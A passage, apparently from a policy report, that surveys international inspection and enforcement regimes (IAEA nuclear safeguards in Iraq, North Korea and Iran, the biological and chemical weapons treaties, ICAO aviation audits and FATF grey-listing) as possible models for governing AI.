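Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. Inspectors photograph the random scratches inside a metal seal before attaching it to a container, then check the seal against the photograph when they remove it, so a replacement would show. A camera above a pool of spent fuel takes a picture every few minutes, which is often enough to catch a crane lifting out a heavy flask. Some equipment sends its data to the agency automatically. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) says the agency recently approved automatic transmission for routine use at the power reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

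Seals and cameras save a great deal of work by showing that nobody has opened a container, so inspectors don't need to measure its contents again. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera stops recording, inspectors have to measure the material again, and they may never learn what happened while it was unmonitored.

Inspectors count containers, weigh a random selection and measure the radiation to check that the contents match the label. They send samples to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, since a few microscopic particles can reveal how far uranium has been enriched there. Routine inspections cover only agreed points in declared plants, and a government may refuse individual inspectors. Iran used that right in September 2023 to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

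### How much could go missing

The agency measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb, allowing for some waste in manufacture. It also sets a timeliness goal for each kind of material, based on how long a government would need to turn it into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time within which inspectors should detect a diversion |
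|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These amounts are, if anything, generous. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a modern design needs less.

About once a year, the operator of a plant measures everything in it, and inspectors check the result against the books. Any gap is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

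MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg, ships 850 kg and ends with 247 kg. The material unaccounted for is 3 kg. Somebody may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. If the measurements are normally accurate to within 2 or 3 kg, the gap is very weak evidence of theft.

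Accounting for nuclear material is easy at a power reactor, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count. It is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. A 1 percent measurement error at a plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the design size of Japan's Rokkasho plant, would leave an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

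A thief could take even more. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, inspectors who want false alarms in no more than one year in twenty have to ignore any gap below about 130 kg. A loss would have to reach about 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities, before they had a 95 percent chance of detecting it from the books.

Balancing the books every month would help inspectors detect a sudden theft. The plant would handle about 667 kg between balances, so the uncertainty would be 6.7 kg, less than one significant quantity. Monthly balances would help less with a slow theft, because the errors accumulate. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the uncertainty over a year is about 23 kg. If they all come from the same badly calibrated instrument, they add up to 80 kg again. Stopping a plant every month to measure its contents would also be very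 expensive.

Something like this happened at Tokai, a much smaller Japanese plant. In 2003 Japan disclosed that over about 25 years the plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected from its records. Officials later reduced the figure to 59 kg after recalculating how much had gone into waste. There is no sign that anyone diverted the plutonium, but the accounts alone could not rule it out. This is why the agency also puts cameras and its own measuring instruments inside such plants.

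### From one plant to a judgement on the whole country

Inspectors used to treat each plant separately. The agency now also asks how a particular country could get material for a bomb, for example by diverting fuel from a declared reactor or building a secret enrichment plant. Its analysts estimate whether each route would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. Inspectors check short routes and those involving the most sensitive material more often. By mid-2025 the agency had applied its latest version of this method to 45 countries. It says the change had little effect on the total number of inspections, so it has mainly moved effort towards the more dangerous routes.

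Every year the agency then draws a conclusion about each country. These are its conclusions for 2024, as reported by the IAEA:

| Conclusion | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 92 |
| Material at the particular sites under safeguards remained in peaceful activities or properly left safeguards | 8 |
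| No conclusion | 15 |

"Declared" is a weaker finding than "all" because inspectors in the 92 countries found nothing wrong with what each government had reported, but could not yet say that it had reported everything. The eight are the five recognised nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. The other 15 have old agreements for countries with little or no nuclear material, which suspend even the duty to make a first report. For 2025, the top group stayed at 75 countries, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

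If inspectors find a problem that the government cannot explain, the director general reports it to the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member governments. The Board can demand action, and if it finds the country in non-compliance, it must report the case to the UN Security Council, though it has sometimes waited months or years to do so. The Board can also cut off the agency's technical help or suspend the country's membership privileges, but only the Security Council can order all states to impose sanctions. Enforcement therefore depends largely on what the most powerful governments want, as *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out.

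### Iraq: correct but incomplete

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing. Until 1991 inspectors concentrated on correctness. They visited Iraq's declared research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, and found the fuel where it should have been. Iraqi scientists were meanwhile working on a bomb in other buildings at the same complex.

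After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to let inspectors go anywhere. With help from foreign intelligence and an Iraqi defector, the inspectors discovered a programme that employed thousands of people and enriched uranium with large electromagnets. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it as inefficient, and few people outside Iraq had expected anyone to revive it. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors photographed lorries carrying away the equipment.

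Iraq had also planned to cheat with the material that inspectors did check. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, it started a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel. Inspections were about six months apart, so Iraq might have had time to work on a bomb before anyone noticed, but the war ended the project first.

Inspectors check a declared plant by comparing its nuclear material with its records, which they can't do for a plant they don't know about. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency could request special inspections at undeclared locations, but the agency still needed a reason to suspect a particular place. Anyone searching for secret data centres would face the same difficulty.

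The Additional Protocol of 1997 was the main response. A country that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, every building on a nuclear site, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit these places and take environmental samples at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. The agency compares the country's reports and the inspectors' findings with satellite images, trade records and information from governments.

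The protocol also eases the problem of exposure that Coe and Vaynman described. A government may cover equipment or keep inspectors away from commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to investigate. But countries can refuse the protocol. By mid-2025, 144 had brought it into force, while 47 others with safeguards agreements, including Brazil and Egypt, had not. Without the protocol, the agency cannot credibly say that a country has no undeclared material.

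### South Africa: an arsenal that was already gone

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six bombs, took them apart around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Inspectors started checking its uranium that autumn without knowing, at least officially, that some of it came from bombs. President F. W. de Klerk did not tell parliament about the weapons until March 1993.

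The inspectors had to work out whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had made. They used the enrichment plant's daily operating records, which went back to the 1970s, to calculate how much it should have produced. At first the amount of uranium-235 that had gone into the plant did not match the amount in its products and waste. The inspectors narrowed the gap by measuring the waste more carefully. They also interviewed former staff, examined the workshops and watched workers fill in the shafts that South Africa had dug in the Kalahari desert for a test.

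In 1993 the IAEA said it had found no sign that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. This was an impressive result, but it depended heavily on the government's cooperation. South Africa had kept good records and let inspectors go almost anywhere. It was about to hand power to its former opponents, so it had good reason to show that the bombs were gone. Inspectors also could not rule out that a small amount of uranium remained hidden, because the error in measuring years of production was large compared with the amount in one bomb.

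### North Korea: caught, then gone

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let its safeguards agreement take effect until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Within months, the agency's samples contradicted this, indicating that it had separated plutonium on several occasions. One isotope of plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium, so the proportion of americium shows when the plutonium was last purified.

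The United States gave the agency satellite photographs of two places where North Korea seemed to be hiding waste from this work. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance and sent the case to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, so the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider.

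The inspectors had done their job well, but North Korea faced little penalty. In 1994 it removed the fuel from its reactor before inspectors could take the measurements that would have shown how much plutonium it had already made. Former US President Jimmy Carter then helped arrange talks, and North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

The freeze lasted eight years, with inspectors on the site. It collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it needed to give only one more day because it had suspended its first withdrawal a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

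Inspectors returned to North Korea for a time in 2007 but have been absent since 2009, and the agency now watches mostly by satellite. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi (2025) described almost continuous steam production at the plutonium laboratory, which suggested that North Korea was separating more plutonium, and a new building that resembled one of its enrichment plants. The agency can tell from satellite images that an enrichment plant is probably running, but it can't measure the uranium the plant produces.

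### Iran before the attacks

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The agency spent most of the next two decades investigating Iran's undeclared work (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*). The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it the next year to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions.

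In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and much more inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the agency had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran then gradually exceeded the limits. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that made its centrifuges, though they could still measure its declared uranium.

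In May 2025 the agency reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at several old sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy* called the evidence of violations clear but noted that the agency had found no sign of a current secret weapons programme. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in nearly two decades (Alvira, 2026, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). Nineteen of its 35 members voted for the resolution, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it.

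Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Israel had been preparing for months, so the Board's vote probably did not cause the attack. But Iran accused the agency's director general of bias, and its parliament passed a law to suspend cooperation. The agency replied that a national law cannot suspend an international agreement.

### What inspectors can see in Iran now

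Just before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. At 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. No other country without nuclear weapons has produced uranium enriched so highly.

In July 2025 the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of the one-month timeliness goal, under which inspectors should have checked this uranium again that summer. By late November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but Iran has not said what happened to the uranium (Murphy, 2026). In February 2026 the agency saw, in satellite images, regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium. It asked to visit, and Iran refused.

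Access briefly improved after the first attacks. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps to restart inspections. By November, inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, the IAEA (2025) reported. The Board then passed a resolution demanding full information about the uranium. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day, which Davenport (2025) attributes to the vote. Even so, Iran kept letting inspectors into undamaged sites until the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, according to the IAEA (2026).

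Since then, inspectors have visited only one of Iran's 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr power plant, in June and September.

| Facilities | Number | Access for inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power reactors, working or under construction | 3 | Continuing |
| Others that the 2025 attacks did not damage | 10 | None since February 2026 |
| Bombed plants that held nuclear material | 7 | None since June 2025 |
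| Bombed research reactor, still under construction | 1 | None since May 2025 |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | 1 | Never |

The last one is the most worrying. Iran told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked. They still don't know exactly where it is or whether it contains any nuclear material. If Iran had applied modified Code 3.1, the agency would have had the plant's design information much earlier.

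Iran told the agency this month that it could not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the agency to keep its work confidential. Russia has sided with Iran on the Board. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that inspectors are ready to return and face no technical obstacle.

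Iran hid nuclear work for years, and its safeguards agreement does not let it choose which plants to open. But Iran also has reason to withhold the exact location of a surviving plant, because an air force could use it and Iran's main enemy sits on the agency's Board. Coe and Vaynman identified the same problem in Iraq. The attacks made it worse, because any country under inspection can now see that admitting inspectors does not protect its plants from bombs.

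The sanctions had a stronger design than the inspections. Under the 2015 deal, if a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto could only help restore the sanctions. Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto for nuclear violations in 1946, and this was a cleverer way around it. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure, and the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) treats the earlier resolutions as back in force since 28 September 2025. Russia and China reject this, and the sanctions have not restored inspectors' access.

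### A small budget for a large job

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the agency's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million goes to nuclear verification. This is about a hundred times what members' fees for GPAI's old secretariat would have totalled, but it has to cover almost the whole world. Only around 300 of the agency's roughly 2,500 staff are inspectors. In 2024 the inspectors and their colleagues carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field checks at over 1,300 places.

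That averages a little over two visits a year to each place, and very roughly €57,000 of the verification budget per visit, including laboratories and equipment. Places differ widely from this average, since a large reprocessing plant needs inspectors almost constantly and a hospital store hardly ever does.

Governments froze the IAEA's 2026 budget at the previous year's level, so over two years the agency will have €51 million less than if its budget had kept up with inflation. Meanwhile, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards has reached a record. Some of the most politically important work relies on donations. The IAEA (2025) estimated the annual cost of applying the Additional Protocol and monitoring the nuclear deal in Iran at €10.4 million, of which voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million.

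### Finding a breach and doing something about it

The agency has been better at checking known sites and following up tips than at discovering secret ones. It missed Iraq's programme before 1991. It also missed Libya's, which Libya gave up in 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain, and a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. North Korea is the best example of inspectors catching a false declaration through their own measurements. In Iran, outsiders found the first secret plants, but it was mainly the agency that established what Iran had done.

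The IAEA's less visible success is that no country is known to have built a bomb from material that inspectors were monitoring at the time. North Korea had to expel the inspectors first, which alerted other countries. Other governments that wanted a bomb have had to build separate, secret plants, which are expensive and risk being discovered. We can't know how many governments this deterred from trying, but that deterrence is probably the agency's greatest contribution.

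When inspectors did find a breach, the response varied with the interests of the great powers. The Security Council punished Iraq and Iran but did little about North Korea until it had tested a bomb. The Board reported Syria to the Council in 2011, but the Council took no action. Syria's new government has since agreed to cooperate, and in 2025, 18 years after the bombing, Grossi reported that samples from one of three locations contained processed uranium.

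Inspectors also cannot make governments act on accurate findings. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. This was correct, but the United States invaded two weeks later.

The five recognised nuclear powers have never had to accept full inspection. Under voluntary agreements like the one Johnson offered in 1967, they open some civilian plants to the agency, which chooses a few to inspect. In 2024 it applied safeguards at ten facilities across the five countries, according to a table from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. The five countries can also withdraw material from safeguards. The United States and China have used the agency to check other countries for decades, but neither has let it inspect its own whole nuclear programme.

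## Chemical and biological weapons treaties, and safety rules for aviation and finance

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, but the treaties on biological and chemical weapons ban those weapons for every member, including the great powers. Of these two treaties, only the chemical one has inspectors, so comparing them gives some idea of what inspection adds.

### A ban without inspectors

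The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members promise not to develop, make or stockpile germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but the treaty doesn't specify a maximum quantity. The United States saw less need for inspectors because President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969 and his advisers thought the weapons had little military value.

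A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Only Russia has formally done so. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a secret weapons programme, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention but began breaking it almost at once. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people there secretly worked on weapons, including anthrax and smallpox.

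In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist who examined the evidence for the CIA, found this plausible. He changed his mind after he led a team to the city in 1992 and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped. Inspectors can't track germs by quantity as they do uranium, because a tiny sample can be grown into any amount.

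Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, exposed the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments confronted Soviet leaders in private, probably because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. No government punished Russia for the violations, which had lasted almost two decades.

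### The protocol that failed in 2001

Members began talks in 1995 on a binding protocol that would add checks, as Whitehair and Brugger recount in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Negotiators had instructions to seek measures that were reliable but "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete draft. Under it, governments would declare their biodefence laboratories, vaccine plants and similar sites, inspectors would visit some of them at random, and members could request an investigation of a suspected breach.

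In late July, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks supported using Tóth's draft, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He said it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and business secrets at risk (International Information Programs, *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"*, 2001).

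Mahley was saying that the inspections would reveal too little about cheating and too much other information. In Coe and Vaynman's model, both problems can exist at once, and when they do, no inspection scheme works. Biology comes close to this case. The same tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and its operators can sterilise it before inspectors arrive. The microbe in the tank may be a company's most valuable secret, and it is also what an inspector would most want to test.

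NTI reports that other governments thought the draft struck a reasonable balance, and that some wanted to adopt it without the United States. Tóth decided this made no sense, because the United States had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. That December the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference broke up in uproar (Brugger, in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*). The talks might have failed anyway, since several countries were still using them to attack Western export controls on biological equipment.

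In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. AI may help analyse trade records and scientific papers, but it would not remove either of Mahley's objections to letting foreigners into a laboratory.

### How the chemical treaty checks industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. According to Jakob's *Chemical weapon control and disarmament*, only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons and the factories that made them. They must also open their civilian chemical industry to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

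The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical to harm people, whether or not it appears on a list. Three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals companies must report and which plants inspectors visit. The 2025 figures come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Category | Example | Main rule | Inspections in 2025 |
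|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX | At most one tonne per country, for purposes such as medicine and protection | 11 |
| Schedule 2: limited industrial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas | Report production and use above small amounts | 49 |
| Schedule 3: made in bulk | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | Report production above 30 tonnes a year | 10 |
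| Other plants making organic chemicals | Factories that could switch to weapons | Report production above 200 tonnes a year, or less for some chemicals | 130 |

A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, and a plant in either of the last two categories gets five days. Inspectors compare the plant with what its government declared and look for signs of scheduled chemicals that shouldn't be there. They normally have only 24 hours to inspect a plant in the last two categories.

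More than 4,000 plants in the last category are open to inspection, so 130 visits reach about 3 percent of them a year. If the OPCW chose entirely at random, a plant's chance of being visited would take about twelve years to reach 30 percent, the detection chance needed to deter cheating in one version of the two-state game. The OPCW does weight its choices towards riskier plants, but a government that wanted to make weapons would probably use a site it hadn't declared.

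The convention deals with undeclared sites through challenge inspections. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused government can cover equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors see, but it must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. That is enough time to clear a room, though traces of nerve agent are hard to remove completely.

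No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accuser would have to name a specific site, which might reveal how its spies had learned of it. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused government could claim innocence and might request an inspection of the accuser in return. The United States has accused several members of violations without using the procedure. The first request will look more provocative the longer members go without making one.

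### Why chemical companies let inspectors in

Chemical companies had a lot to lose from inspections, but their trade associations helped design them. Iraq had used imported chemicals to gas Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s, and a German company had helped Libya build a weapons plant, so the industry's reputation was suffering. Governments and companies also held dozens of trial inspections before the treaty was finished, which helped them learn what an inspector needed to see and let companies object while the rules could still change.

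The treaty also gave countries a financial reason to join. Members may not supply Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members or, since April 2000, trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them. Exporters of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members need a certificate stating how the buyer will use them. The American chemical industry estimated that it could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the treaty as one of the models for its plan to restrict the computing power that AI developers can use.

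To protect trade secrets, plant managers can keep inspectors away from equipment unrelated to the declaration, and the OPCW restricts who may read the reports. Its deputy head describes the policy as a balance between disclosing enough to show compliance and protecting sensitive information (OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025)). The Confidentiality Commission is meant to settle disputes if a secret leaks.

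The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country. The treaty contains neither exception, and inspections would be much less useful if every member adopted both.

American drug companies never accepted random visits under the biological protocol. Their secrets were probably harder to protect than those of a bulk solvent plant, and Tóth's draft did not threaten them with the kind of trade losses that chemical companies faced. The chemical industry's consent is therefore encouraging only for cases where inspectors can check a plant without learning its most valuable secrets.

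### What the OPCW has achieved

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, at a plant in Kentucky. Eight countries had now destroyed all the chemical agents they had declared, a total of 72,304 tonnes, according to NACWC, India's authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia and the United States had owned nearly all of it. Under this convention, unlike the nuclear treaty, the two largest military powers let international inspectors watch them destroy a whole class of weapon.

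Russia and the United States both missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Other members of the treaty complained but imposed no penalty. This was reasonable, because both countries were visibly spending billions of dollars on the work and nobody else could have done it for them.

Syria shows the limits of checking what a government declares. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, when the United States was threatening air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships took away in 2014. But chemical attacks continued, with the last reported in 2019, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute.

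Inspectors had doubted the declaration from the start. By May 2026, they had settled only seven of the 26 problems they had raised with it since 2014, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria had declared 26 places connected with chemical weapons, but after President Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, the OPCW gathered information on more than 100 others.

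Syria's new government has been much more cooperative, but it does not control everything. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found that someone had removed them a month earlier, reportedly to a scrapyard. In May a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In August the OPCW confirmed the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first time since 2014 that it had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons inside Syria (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

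Assad's government faced few penalties for this within the OPCW. In 2017, Russia and China vetoed UN Security Council sanctions on Syria. In April 2021, OPCW members took away Syria's vote by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, Oman Observer reported. Russia, China and Iran were among those voting against.

Syria was supposed to complete its declaration before getting its vote back. By May 2026 it had completed none of the required steps, but members had loosened the condition. They restored its rights in July, citing "a significant change in circumstances" (Reuters, 2026). Reuters described the original suspension as largely symbolic. Restoring the rights was probably sensible, since the people who had lied were no longer in power.

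### Nerve agents and a powerful suspect

In March 2018 someone put Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, on the door handle of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. He survived, but a local woman died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison and gave it to her. Six months before the attack, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of chemical weapons. A British public inquiry concluded in 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the operation. Russia denies any involvement.

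Britain could have asked for a challenge inspection in Russia, but instead invited the OPCW to take samples in Salisbury. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed which chemical had been used but did not say who had used it, because that was not part of their task. In 2019 members added the Novichok family to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists.

Russia's best-known opposition leader, Alexei Navalny, survived poisoning with a similar nerve agent in 2020 and died in prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the poison used in 2024 was epibatidine, a toxin found in a South American frog. The treaty's schedules don't list epibatidine, but the OPCW's head said the treaty covers poisoning with any chemical. The OPCW has also confirmed that samples from Ukrainian battlefields contained CS, a riot-control gas that the treaty bans in war.

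The OPCW can name culprits on its own authority only for attacks in Syria, because its members set up an investigation team for that country alone. Its governing bodies would have to decide to do the same for any other country. In March 2026, the director-general told members that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative" over alleged attacks in Sudan.

Individual governments have punished Russia, mainly by expelling diplomats and imposing sanctions. Russia has also lost some standing in the OPCW. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, receiving 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111, according to Ukraine's foreign minister, quoted by Ukrinform. Being denied a seat is unlikely to make a country that is willing to invade its neighbour give up a weapon.

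Inspectors did make it harder to deny the facts. When the Soviet government blamed meat for the deaths in Sverdlovsk, no international body could check this explanation, and the truth came out only 13 years later. In Salisbury, independent laboratories identified the poison within weeks.

### Aviation: an audit, then a closed runway

A failed check can have much more serious consequences in two systems outside arms control. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency founded under a 1944 treaty, sets standards for areas such as pilot licences and aircraft maintenance, which governments apply to their own airlines. ICAO's auditors examine the governments, not the airlines, to check whether each country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors, and a record of fixing the problems those inspectors find. If the auditors find a serious danger and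 the government does not correct it in time, ICAO reports this on its website.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot stop a flight, but each country decides who may land there. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began rating foreign regulators in the early 1990s, after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. If a country's regulator fails, its airlines may keep their existing US routes under closer supervision but may not add new ones. Some proposals for an AI agency copy this arrangement, leaving enforcement to individual countries.

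Thailand went through both processes. ICAO audited it in January 2015 and found that officials had certified airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights within about three months. In June, after Thailand missed its deadline, ICAO put a red flag beside its name, and in December the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating.

The American decision had little effect on Thailand at first, because Thai Airways had dropped its last American route in October. The Asian restrictions hurt more, since budget and charter airlines had to cancel flights in the markets where they were growing. Thailand replaced its regulator, hired British experts and re-examined its airlines. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017. The FAA did not restore its top rating until April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade. The pressure worked, although Thailand also had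 reason to protect its own passengers.

### Finance: a list that banks read

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Officials from other countries review each country's laws and how well they work in practice. Countries that have serious weaknesses and agree to a plan to fix them go on the grey list for increased monitoring. A stricter list, the black list, contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

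FATF's lists have force because banks and their supervisors use them. When FATF updated the lists on 30 October 2026, the US Treasury's financial crime unit told American banks to take FATF's view of each country into account (Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026)). Ignoring the warning can get a bank into trouble with its regulator, so banks ask customers from listed countries for more documents, charge them more or turn them away.

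Monaco is a recent example. A review published in January 2023 found weaknesses in how it investigated and punished money laundering. Monaco did not fix enough of them over the next year or so, and FATF grey-listed it in June 2024. Monaco promised, among other things, to seize more criminal assets and strengthen its financial intelligence unit. The EU added Monaco to its own high-risk list in 2025, which obliged European banks to check transactions there more closely.

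Two years after putting Monaco on its grey list, FATF gave the country's reforms preliminary approval, subject to a visit by assessors (Tanti (2026), in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). It took Monaco off the list that October, along with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It kept Vietnam on the list and warned it about slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

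It is hard to say how much the listing cost Monaco, which is rich and has close ties to France, but there is a better estimate for developing and middle-income countries. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, calculated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. Countries are often already in trouble when they are listed, and the effect of that trouble is difficult to separate from the effect of the list, but even half that figure would be a heavy penalty.

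Some of the harm falls on people who are not the intended targets. Banks may find it cheaper to drop a whole country than to examine each customer, which makes it hard for migrants to send money home and for charities to pay their staff. FATF now asks banks not to disrupt humanitarian aid and legitimate trade with Myanmar, according to ANI's *FATF Updates High-Risk Jurisdictions List* (2026).

### Who pays for a breach

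| | Who finds a breach | Who can impose a cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Nobody has the job | Security Council, subject to veto | Nothing, after the Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | OPCW inspectors | Members by vote, or the Security Council | Syria lost its vote for five years |
| Aviation | ICAO and foreign regulators | Any country that receives flights | Thai airlines lost new routes |
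| Finance | Officials from other countries | Banks and their regulators | Monaco's customers faced more checks |

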